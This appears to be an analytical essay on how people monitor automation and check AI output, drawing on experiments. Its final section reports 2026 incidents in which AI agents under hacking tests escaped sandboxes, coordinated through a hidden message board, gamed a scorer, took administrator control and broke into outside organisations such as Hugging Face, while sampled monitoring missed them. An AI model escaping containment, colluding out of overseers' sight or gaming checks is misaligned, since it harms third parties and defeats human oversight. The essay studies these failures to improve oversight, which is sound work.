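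Participants also differed widely in their readiness to report, which has a standard deviation of 1.9 on the scale of *a* in the model. Suppose an aid that starts at 90% goes through 100 separate stretches of 100 trials and loses five points in ten of those stretches. The next table compares a typical participant with participants one standard deviation more and less ready to report.

| Participant | Declines missed, out of 10 | False reports, out of 90 |
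|---|---|---|
| Reports readily | 1.1 | 35 |
| Typical | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Reports reluctantly | 8.4 | 1.3 |

Telling people to be more suspicious would move them up this table, and telling them to raise fewer false alarms would move them down, but neither instruction would make them better at distinguishing a decline in reliability from bad luck. Part of this trade-off comes from the model's assumption that everyone is equally sensitive to lost reliability. In practice, some people are presumably better than others at both catching declines and avoiding false alarms.

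Better record-keeping would not have helped these participants much either. A clerk who knew that the aid normally makes ten errors in 100 trials could count its errors and report a decline if there were 15 or more. If errors occur independently at random, she would raise a false report 7% of the time and detect a five-point loss 54% of the time. A typical participant did about as well, at 9% and 55%. The main obstacle seems to be that 100 trials are too few to distinguish a five-point decline from chance.

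### What a status message could save

When somebody already knows why an aid has become less reliable, such as a technician who has switched off a component, they can message the monitor at once. Without a message, a typical participant using the 90% aid would let about 77 of the first 100 outputs pass before reporting a five-point drop, or 44 before reporting a ten-point drop. (These averages interpolate between the model's probabilities and count anyone who never reports a drop as waiting for all 100 outputs.) In both cases, the aid would make about four more errors than usual before the participant reported the drop.

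The four errors were trivial in this experiment because participants verified every output. A reviewer who spot-checks one letter in ten would need about ten times as many letters to collect the same evidence, so about 40 more wrong letters would pass in the meantime. At Überlingen, a message about the missing conflict alert needed to prevent only one error.

A message that nothing has changed is useful too. With the 75% aid, almost a third of typical participants would have reported a decline that had not happened. In a workplace, each of those reports could lead someone to stop a system or call out an engineer unnecessarily.

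If nobody knows that a system has got worse, any warning must be based on its record of errors. A program that counted errors over 100 outputs would do no better than the clerk, but a program can also combine the records of many people. If ten reviewers each check 100 outputs and the program raises a warning at 120 errors or more, it will detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% more than 99% of the time, with false warnings about 2% of the time. Each reviewer would have seen an unremarkable number of errors, much as each supervisor at Buncefield did with the sticking gauge. This works only if the reviewers are not too complacent to notice and record the errors.

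### Where status messages fail

Too many warnings make people stop responding. If the aid declines in one stretch out of ten, the clerk's rule applied to 100 stretches produces about five genuine warnings and between six and seven false ones. Schuler cites work by Bliss in which some participants ignored every alarm when half or fewer were genuine, so they might well have ignored the clerk's warnings too. A program that pooled 1,000 outputs each time would produce about ten genuine warnings and two false ones, so people would have much better reason to respond.

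People also need the means and the time to check a warning. In a comparison by Bliss, participants who could not validate alarms were much more likely to respond to all of them. Schuler also describes four experiments that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2014, set in a simulated chemical plant. When few alarms were genuine and participants could not check them, they left many unanswered. They ignored far fewer once they could look up the underlying data, even when doing so took more effort. But they ignored alarms again when their other work increased.

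The wording also matters. Schuler reports an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. They were right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46%, still less than half, when it was given as counts of patients. Monitors would probably find "four of the last ten warnings were genuine" easier to use than "40% predictive value" with a detection rate attached.

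It is uncertain how well these findings apply to professionals. The Berlin experiments used engineering students, who had at most a few days of practice. A reactor operator knows her plant far better, and her job depends on monitoring it properly. She has also had years to learn that the alarms nearly always work, and experiments with an aid that fails every few minutes cannot reproduce that experience. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts show both complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Professionals therefore probably make similar kinds of mistakes to the students, but the students' error rates are probably a poor guide to theirs.

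## Experiments on people who check AI output

The students in the Berlin experiments watched a simulated life-support system through gauges and a diagnostic aid. A reviewer of AI output has one advantage over them, which is that she can directly see the draft or diagnosis she has to judge. But she can have the same two gaps in knowledge as the people in the control rooms. She may not know about the AI's weaknesses or recent changes to it, and she may not know which errors her review is meant to catch.

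Researchers who study people checking AI output often plant the errors themselves, so unlike accident investigators, they can count the errors people miss. Fewer have varied what they tell reviewers beforehand, and those experiments are easier to understand once the reader knows how reviewers perform with an ordinary briefing.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

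More recent trials use language models. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with some training in AI, worked through diagnostic cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described the planned trial in a protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Physicians who received some wrong recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, while those who received only correct ones scored 84.9%.

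The 11.6-point difference may overstate how much wrong advice misled the physicians, because even a doctor who spotted every wrong recommendation would have lacked the help that the other group received. A comparison with unaided doctors separates the effect of being misled from the effect of lacking help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

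Doctors can also distrust an answer without being able to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tried each case before seeing the model's response, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not help. Yet they were much more likely to rate biased responses as neutral or negative. The margins of error are very wide, so the study supports the direction of these effects but gives little information about their size.

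Seeing the model's reasoning seems to help in other settings. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several output formats on radiology cases. Doctors who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI support, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the model's standard answer. These figures measure overall accuracy, which explanations could raise by making doctors more willing to accept correct advice as well as by helping them spot errors.

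*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports the most reassuring trial, in which general cardiologists worked with a medical language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the patient's records, in 6.5% of its responses. According to the researchers, the cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with the model's help. They often called the hallucinations mild. One was an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

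*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Researchers planted errors in some of its ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

The experts could also revise their own ratings. They revised 21% of the 312 ratings where the AI was wrong, and about 11 of those revisions went in the wrong direction. *EduPanel* treats the low revision rate as a gap between noticing an error and acting on it, but an expert whose own rating is right should not change it when the AI disagrees. It seems more important that the experts let most of the planted errors pass but rarely adopted them in their own ratings. Forming their own judgement first may have protected them, but proving that would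 take a comparison with experts who see the AI's rating first.

### A clearer display

Reviewers increasingly check the work of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as comparing prices across websites. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies by Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps with screenshots.

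In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right total.

In the second study, participants judged an AI agent's finished tasks using one of three summaries. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

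For the third study, the researchers built a display organized around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each participant checked four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
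| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the display. The counts in the table were calculated from their percentages and averages. The rise came entirely from people rejecting two fewer correct answers, and the display did not help anyone catch an additional error. The time saving could be due to chance in a study this small, and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant.

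The display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent's own record described as met, so the reviewer saw a tick even when the record was wrong. One participant remarked that the system seemed completely confident in its ticks. Buncefield had a similar weakness, because all three level alarms depended on the gauge that stuck.

### Errors that take knowledge to see

In the largest of the recent experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually written these suggested figures themselves. Each person checked ten figures, and the first three were all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong.

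Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and the others only had to reject it. Those who had to supply a value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but accuracy did not differ in a model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors.

So the extra effort made people more reluctant to object, without making them less accurate overall. Whether that matters depends on the job. If the insurance reviewer has to look up the right policy figure every time she rejects a draft, she may approve a few more wrong letters. Making fewer unnecessary corrections doesn't make up for a claimant receiving the wrong sum.

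Neither accuracy score is impressive, since somebody who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the definition rules | 31% |

The definition rules, which explained what made a figure wrong, were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but more than two-thirds of participants still accepted a figure that broke them. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly. Participants who made these mistakes needed to understand the subject better, and a reminder to look harder would hardly have helped them.

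In Beck's experiment, three wrong suggestions at the start made no difference to how people treated the next seven. But in the Berlin experiment, students who had seen the aid fail caught far more of its later failures. The results probably differ because the Berlin students received feedback after each practice run, while Beck's participants do not appear to have learned which of the first three suggestions were wrong.

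### Warning that the AI can be wrong

Many AI products carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using conversational or other advisory AI and found that such general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with the standard warning as without it. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false statements.

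Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification. So when a warning doesn't reduce reliance, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. These failures call for different remedies. Still, Vicente and Matute's experiment suggests that warnings are of some use.

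Some participants in the greenhouse gas experiment had completed a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Because the survey measured opinions people already held, this result does not show that employers should try to make reviewers more suspicious. A notice on a screen may not produce the same scepticism.

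The benefit of suspicion also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose suspicion makes a reviewer reject ten more of every 100 correct outputs and ten more of every 100 wrong ones. If four in seven outputs are wrong, as in that experiment, she makes about 2.9 more correct decisions per 200 outputs. If 5% are wrong, she catches one more error per 200 outputs but rejects 19 more correct ones.

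### Stating how accurate the AI is

An accuracy figure is more specific than a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

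Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing each physician's group. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points per case.

This is the best recent evidence that telling doctors more about an AI improves their work, but it does not show that stating the error rate caused the improvement, because everyone in the treatment group received both the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The benchmark figure is a briefing that stays the same for every case, while the traffic light changes from case to case and so works more like an alarm. A doctor who sees a red light knows which recommendation to examine, even if she understands ChatGPT no better than before.

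I suspect the light produced most of the effect, because a doctor can't use a single accuracy figure to tell the three bad recommendations from the three good ones. If so, the trial mainly shows the value of a second detector, and a hospital that adopted it would have to tell its doctors how often the light is wrong. The other three models may miss the same errors as ChatGPT, and doctors might then examine a bad recommendation less closely because the light is green.

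The two trials used different models and different comparisons, so the 7.6-point gain in this one does not mean that the extra information recovered two-thirds of the 11.6 points lost in the earlier one.

What a stated error rate should do on its own is easier to work out in theory. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI's draft for a single possible error. If she wants to minimise the total time lost, counting the damage from missed errors, she should check for

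*V* = *κ* × ln(*q* / *q*₀) minutes, where *q*₀ = *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

Here *q* is her estimate of the error rate, *κ* is the average number of minutes needed to find an error, *c* is the number of minutes lost if she misses one, and *R* is the number of minutes needed to repair one she finds. Checking is not worth her time when *q* is below *q*₀. With Lijo's example values of *κ* = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, *q*₀ is 0.85%.

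A worker who knows that the AI errs in 30% of drafts should check each one for about 18 minutes, and she will miss an error in 0.85% of them. If she wrongly believes the rate is 3%, she checks for about 6 minutes and misses an error in 8.5%. She spends 11.5 fewer minutes on each draft but misses ten times as many errors. Underestimating the AI by the same factor does much less harm, because she only wastes some time on checking.

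### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo also ran an experiment. When the stated error rate was 3% and the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no checking, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. When the true rate was stated, every review involved some checking and no errors remained. These results are easy to mistake for a finding about people, but they are not one.

The reviewers were all copies of one language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking financial briefs that another model had drafted. Lijo writes that the test provides no direct evidence about people. The instructions counted each figure looked up as 3 minutes lost and each error missed as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5%. A model that stopped checking when told the error rate was 3% was largely following the arithmetic in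 its instructions.

In nearly every review with a truthful error rate, the reviewer checked either all nine figures or none, whereas the formula calls for a gradual change. Human reviewers may not switch so abruptly. After days of experience with an aid, Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants followed it equally often regardless of what they had been told about it.

In another set of runs, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. This suggests that companies that use one AI to check another should not rely on such an instruction.

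### Warning of a particular weakness

A more specific briefing describes the kind of task or output on which the AI tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report in their review that Cabrera and colleagues gave people such descriptions in three domains, and that people became better at verifying errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. Of the briefings in the review, this one had the clearest effect on detection, while general warnings at most changed attitudes. Blanchard and colleagues consider the approach promising but say there is still little evidence for it.

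Briefing people on the AI's common errors should work because they then know where to focus their checking. An insurance reviewer who hears that the AI often quotes last year's excess on home policies can check that figure in letters about those policies.

A list of weaknesses helps only with errors that the person checking the output can recognise. The greenhouse gas rules were specific, but most people could not apply them. Microsoft's display showed requirements and assumptions that pointed participants to places where the agent might have gone wrong. Participants liked this information but did not catch more errors. A briefing on a technical weakness probably needs a worked example of the error, and perhaps some practice at finding it.

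Instruction in using an AI is different from instruction in where it fails, and it may even backfire. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly. Lijo restates the results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 min |

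The consultants who received an overview of how to prompt GPT-4 worked fastest and were wrong most often. One plausible explanation is that the overview made them more confident in the tool without telling them that this task was beyond it. The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no group that was warned about the weakness. A company that trains its reviewers only to get good results from an AI should at least consider the possibility.

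### Accountability and assigned checks

A popular proposal is to tell reviewers that they will be held accountable for missed errors, and some laws impose duties on the people who oversee AI. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list varied who was accountable. Among the experiments described here, the closest thing was a bonus in the greenhouse gas study, which offered half the participants £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

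Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. A small bonus is also a weak substitute for the threat of losing a licence. The result fits the pattern of errors in that study, because incentives can't help people catch errors they don't know how to recognise.

Court cases show that accountability does not guarantee checking. Blanchard and colleagues describe courts in several countries that penalised lawyers for submitting AI-generated filings with invented citations. The lawyers were professionally responsible for their filings, and citations are among the easiest claims to check. But like accident reports, these cases cover only failures, and nobody has counted the lawyers who checked their citations because they feared a penalty.

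An assigned check gives the reviewer a definite task, such as comparing every policy figure with the database before sending the letter, and would address the second gap more directly than a warning. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned the same check to some reviewers but not others. The requirements in Microsoft's third study were a kind of checklist, but the display had already ticked them off, which is nearly the opposite of having the reviewer do the check.

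Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group a description of the AI's main weakness, a second group a specific check to carry out, a third group both, and a fourth neither. Suppose that 31% of people catch a rule-based error without help and that an assigned check would raise this to 45%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 190 people per group if each person met one such error. An online study could easily recruit that many, though each of Microsoft's studies had only 12 participants.

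The experiment should also count errors that the check does not cover. The Berlin students who had learned to expect missed faults were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. A reviewer told to compare policy figures might do so faithfully but stop reading the rest of the letter.

### Workload

A good briefing is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to act on it. AI tools can cause this shortage of time, because people produce drafts and code faster while the number of reviewers stays the same. Lijo models the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes as 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*), so each extra minute of review adds less than the one before. Under this model, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would catch only 68% with half the time per item.

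Suppose developers double their output and the reviewers get no extra hours. If the error rate stays the same, the code contains twice as many errors and the reviewers miss 32% of them instead of 10%, so more than six times as many errors get through. The 10% miss rate is invented, but the example shows why a modest fall in attention per item can do a lot of damage.

Field data on workload are harder to interpret. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers working on real projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. In Lijo's analysis of METR's published data, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes making fixes after code review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they could not. This difference could be due to chance.

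Even a clear difference in how much developers fixed would not show how many errors the reviewers missed, because developers fix only what a reviewer sends back. The difference could reflect either the number of errors in the code or how closely reviewers read it. Any study that relies on a firm's review logs has this problem, however many comments and approvals it counts. To measure how many errors reviewers catch in their normal work, a firm would have to plant errors or pay someone to re-examine a random sample of approved work.

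### What the reviewer sees and what she doesn't

A person reviewing AI output always has the output and often a record of how the AI produced it, whereas a control-room operator whose alarm has failed may have nothing that would reveal the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In the other 28% of runs, even a careful reader would have found nothing in the record to contradict the error before the run failed. A language model annotated the records and no human reviewers took part, so the results are evidence only of what a reader could have found.

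Because reviewers have the output in front of them, how useful a briefing is depends on how thoroughly they can check it. A reviewer who can verify every output completely does not need to know that the AI has become less accurate, since she will catch the extra errors anyway. If she checks only a sample, or relies on a second program to flag suspicious drafts, the briefing helps her decide how much to check. Most reviewers probably work this way, at least on busy days.

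A person checking AI output often has a worse view of the system itself than an operator does. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 runs by one agent team and found that in 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the agent that coordinated the work. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that none of the agents had written. Somebody who received only that answer would have had no sign that the system had broken down. Salem and FirstEnergy had the same kind of silent failure, and a similar remedy applies here, which is to show a status message that the run ended early and nobody should trust the answer.

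A control-room operator can often check an alarm against an independent gauge, but a reviewer of AI output tends to get her extra evidence from the AI she is checking, which writes the answer, the explanation and the record of its steps. This may be why explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, as Blanchard and colleagues report. Links to sources are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, and they let the reviewer check the claim against something the AI did not write.

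Someone who reads one letter at a time is also unlikely to notice that the whole system is deteriorating. Tan and colleagues' participants struggled to detect a five-point decline even when that was their only job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes dividing the work. In its example, an AI assesses job applicants from video interviews. One person handles individual cases and looks for poor audio, speech-recognition errors and accents that could mislead the system. Another follows benchmarks over time, such as shifts in the ratings of different groups. A third assesses whether the reported problems are unfair. Each reports problems to the others.

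Under this framework, someone at the insurance company other than the reviewer would track the rate of wrong policy figures. When the rate rose, that person would message her and tell her what to check in the meantime. The framework is a proposal, and its effect on detection is unknown. None of the experiments described here tested telling participants, partway through the work, that the AI had just become less reliable. FirstEnergy's operators needed that kind of message when their alarms failed at 14:14.

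## AI laboratories' test incidents of 2026: what the people in charge knew

Between January and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations, while the staff running the tests believed the agents were contained. The companies wanted to measure how well their models could hack, so they gave the agents practice targets and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. That left the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, as the main safeguard, so someone needed to know quickly if it failed.

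In the published accounts, nobody was watching these tests as an operator watches a control panel. OpenAI had on-call staff who investigated when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran an automated review of a sample of the records afterwards. Most of the information about what the staff knew comes from the companies.

### How OpenAI meant to contain its agents

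OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026 about the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent worked in its own container and was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. Agents could get software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network that was meant partly to reduce contact with the outside world. But Artifactory could fetch files from the internet, and many agents shared one login to it, so a flaw in the store could give them access to the internet.

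METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another. But about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages in the store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer.

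OpenAI's staff had several chances to discover this.

| Date | What reached OpenAI's staff | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
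| 5 July | An alert after the package store crashed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the store |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

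### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

On 27 June, the on-call staff worked out that agents in ExploitGym, the hacking test, were using the package store to leave messages for each other and to get to other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the staff thought the test could continue. Perhaps signs of hacking were easy to dismiss because they came from a hacking test. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the evening before, but responders do not seem to have learned this until the store crashed eight days later.

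On 5 July they took the store offline. They rebuilt it without the shared login and blocked the routes they knew the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again. They also found another way to leave messages.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or why the agents' communication mattered, at the time of the rebuild. The on-call staff had identified the board in June. OpenAI does not say whether anyone passed that finding on, whether the same people responded in July, or who decided to resume the tests. There may have been a failed handover like the one at Texas City, where the day operator did not know what the night operator had filled. The leaders might also have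 received a report and missed its importance.

The sighting in May is just as hard to interpret. Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic that OpenAI had acknowledged the sighting but that nobody had escalated its significance. OpenAI's report records what the team saw in May and what the leaders did not know in July, but not what the team did with its observation. OpenAI does concede that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

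Stopping the test on 27 June would not have removed the flaw that agents used in July, since nobody had found it yet. Stopping the test might still have helped if it had led OpenAI to ask why agents could talk to each other at all. By 5 July the responders were dealing with a server that had been broken into, and they repaired it. The contractors at Buncefield had similarly got the sticking gauge working again on each visit.

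### Why OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July

None of the alerts that OpenAI describes came from the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, which agents were attacking in separate test runs. Without those attacks, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have had to wait for a call from Hugging Face, whose own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package store.

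Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July could have led OpenAI to ask whether its own agents were responsible. In its enquiry the next day, OpenAI treated itself only as a possible victim. Many companies had data at Hugging Face and had reason to make the same enquiry. OpenAI's enquiry looks obtuse in hindsight because people there had seen agents get online in May and take over a server in July, but Dekker's warning about hindsight applies here too. OpenAI does not say whether the sender knew about those earlier events.

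On 19 July, responders still had no sign that their alert was related to Hugging Face. They found the link by following files that agents had been storing in an account on an outside service, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Both companies had also found the same outside account.

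That was nine days after agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and almost eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

Outside researchers have not checked OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and did. METR says the company's investigation process was outside the scope of its review. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the formal review period began on 26 June, but virtually all the agent records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's description is therefore the only evidence about the decision on 27 June to let the test run.

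### Anthropic, Irregular and the open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact the connection was open, so the model could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment. In three separate incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

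Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments and, according to ComplexDiscovery, also operated them. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and says that neither company knew about it until the review in July. Anthropic does not say what each company had understood. Irregular might have thought that Anthropic wanted internet access, or each might have expected the other to test the connection. We don't know who was supposed to check that the prompt matched the environment.

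Anthropic's posts don't establish whether anyone was responsible for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. It may have been nobody's job, like warning neighbouring control centres about Zurich's telephone outage. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the environment, and lists a process for verifying the seal among the further layers of defence it had needed.

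It is also unclear who was responsible for the records. Anthropic says that both companies could have more thoroughly reviewed the network logs or the transcripts, which record each model's reasoning and actions. Casar asked whether anyone at either company had noticed anything odd before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. In his follow-up letter of 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not answered.

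Anthropic started looking for incidents of its own on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed one. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had existed for about three months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic calls its review proactive, while Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Both points seem fair, since no victim had complained, but Anthropic searched only after a competitor's accident.

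The quick search also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across those transcripts in August, about seven months after the break-in, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

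### How much a sample can catch

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic initially reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how large its routine samples were. If reviewers had picked 10% of runs at random and recognised every break-in they saw, they would have had a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶). With a 1% sample, the chance would have been 6%. Two of the incidents consisted of a single run each, so a 10% sample would have had a 90% chance of missing each one.

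Sampling works well for estimating how often a system makes ordinary mistakes, as the insurance company needs to do with its letters, but it is a poor way to find a few disastrous runs. Here the fault was in the environment, so a much easier check was available. Trying once to open an outside web page before the test began could have revealed the fault, whatever the models did later.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular said that there had been no sandbox escape and that it had no open issues.

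It makes sense for a shared contractor to run the connection test, since one routine there protects every customer. But if each customer assumes the contractor has done the test, a single omission can expose them all. Like the maintenance contractor at Buncefield, Irregular might have been able to see a pattern that no single customer could, but according to Anthropic, it did not know the connection was open.

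### How far the control-room comparison holds

| | FirstEnergy, 2003 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | The alarm program | The barrier between the tests and the internet | The same kind of barrier, left open by mistake |
| Warning to the people responsible | None from the alarm system | A staff sighting and two alerts before the attack | None reported |
| Who was watching | Operators on shift | On-call staff, when an alert sounded | Mostly automated review of a sample, afterwards |
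| What led to discovery | A conversation with support staff | A third alert, then contact with Hugging Face | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time to discovery | 88 minutes | 9 days from the first break-in at Hugging Face | About 3 months, and 7 for the fourth case |

Anthropic's case fits the definition of a silent failure well. Nothing showed that the connection was open, so, as at Salem, nobody could have briefed the staff about it before it was discovered.

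OpenAI's case is closer to Buncefield. People at OpenAI had seen the problem more than once, each time in a form that seemed manageable, but they had no shared view of how the occurrences were connected. Better communication might have given them one, and so might a rule that took the decision away from whoever was on call.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to duties. Operators at Salem and FirstEnergy were assigned to watch and lost the means to do it, but neither AI company says it had assigned anyone to watch these tests continuously. The companies also don't say what their on-call staff had been told about the sandbox, or whether anyone had warned those staff that agents were getting out, so we can't call this complacency.

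Scale is another difference. The message board received more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute, while tens of thousands of agents were running. No shift of people could have read them all. Even after the attack had been identified, METR's researchers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

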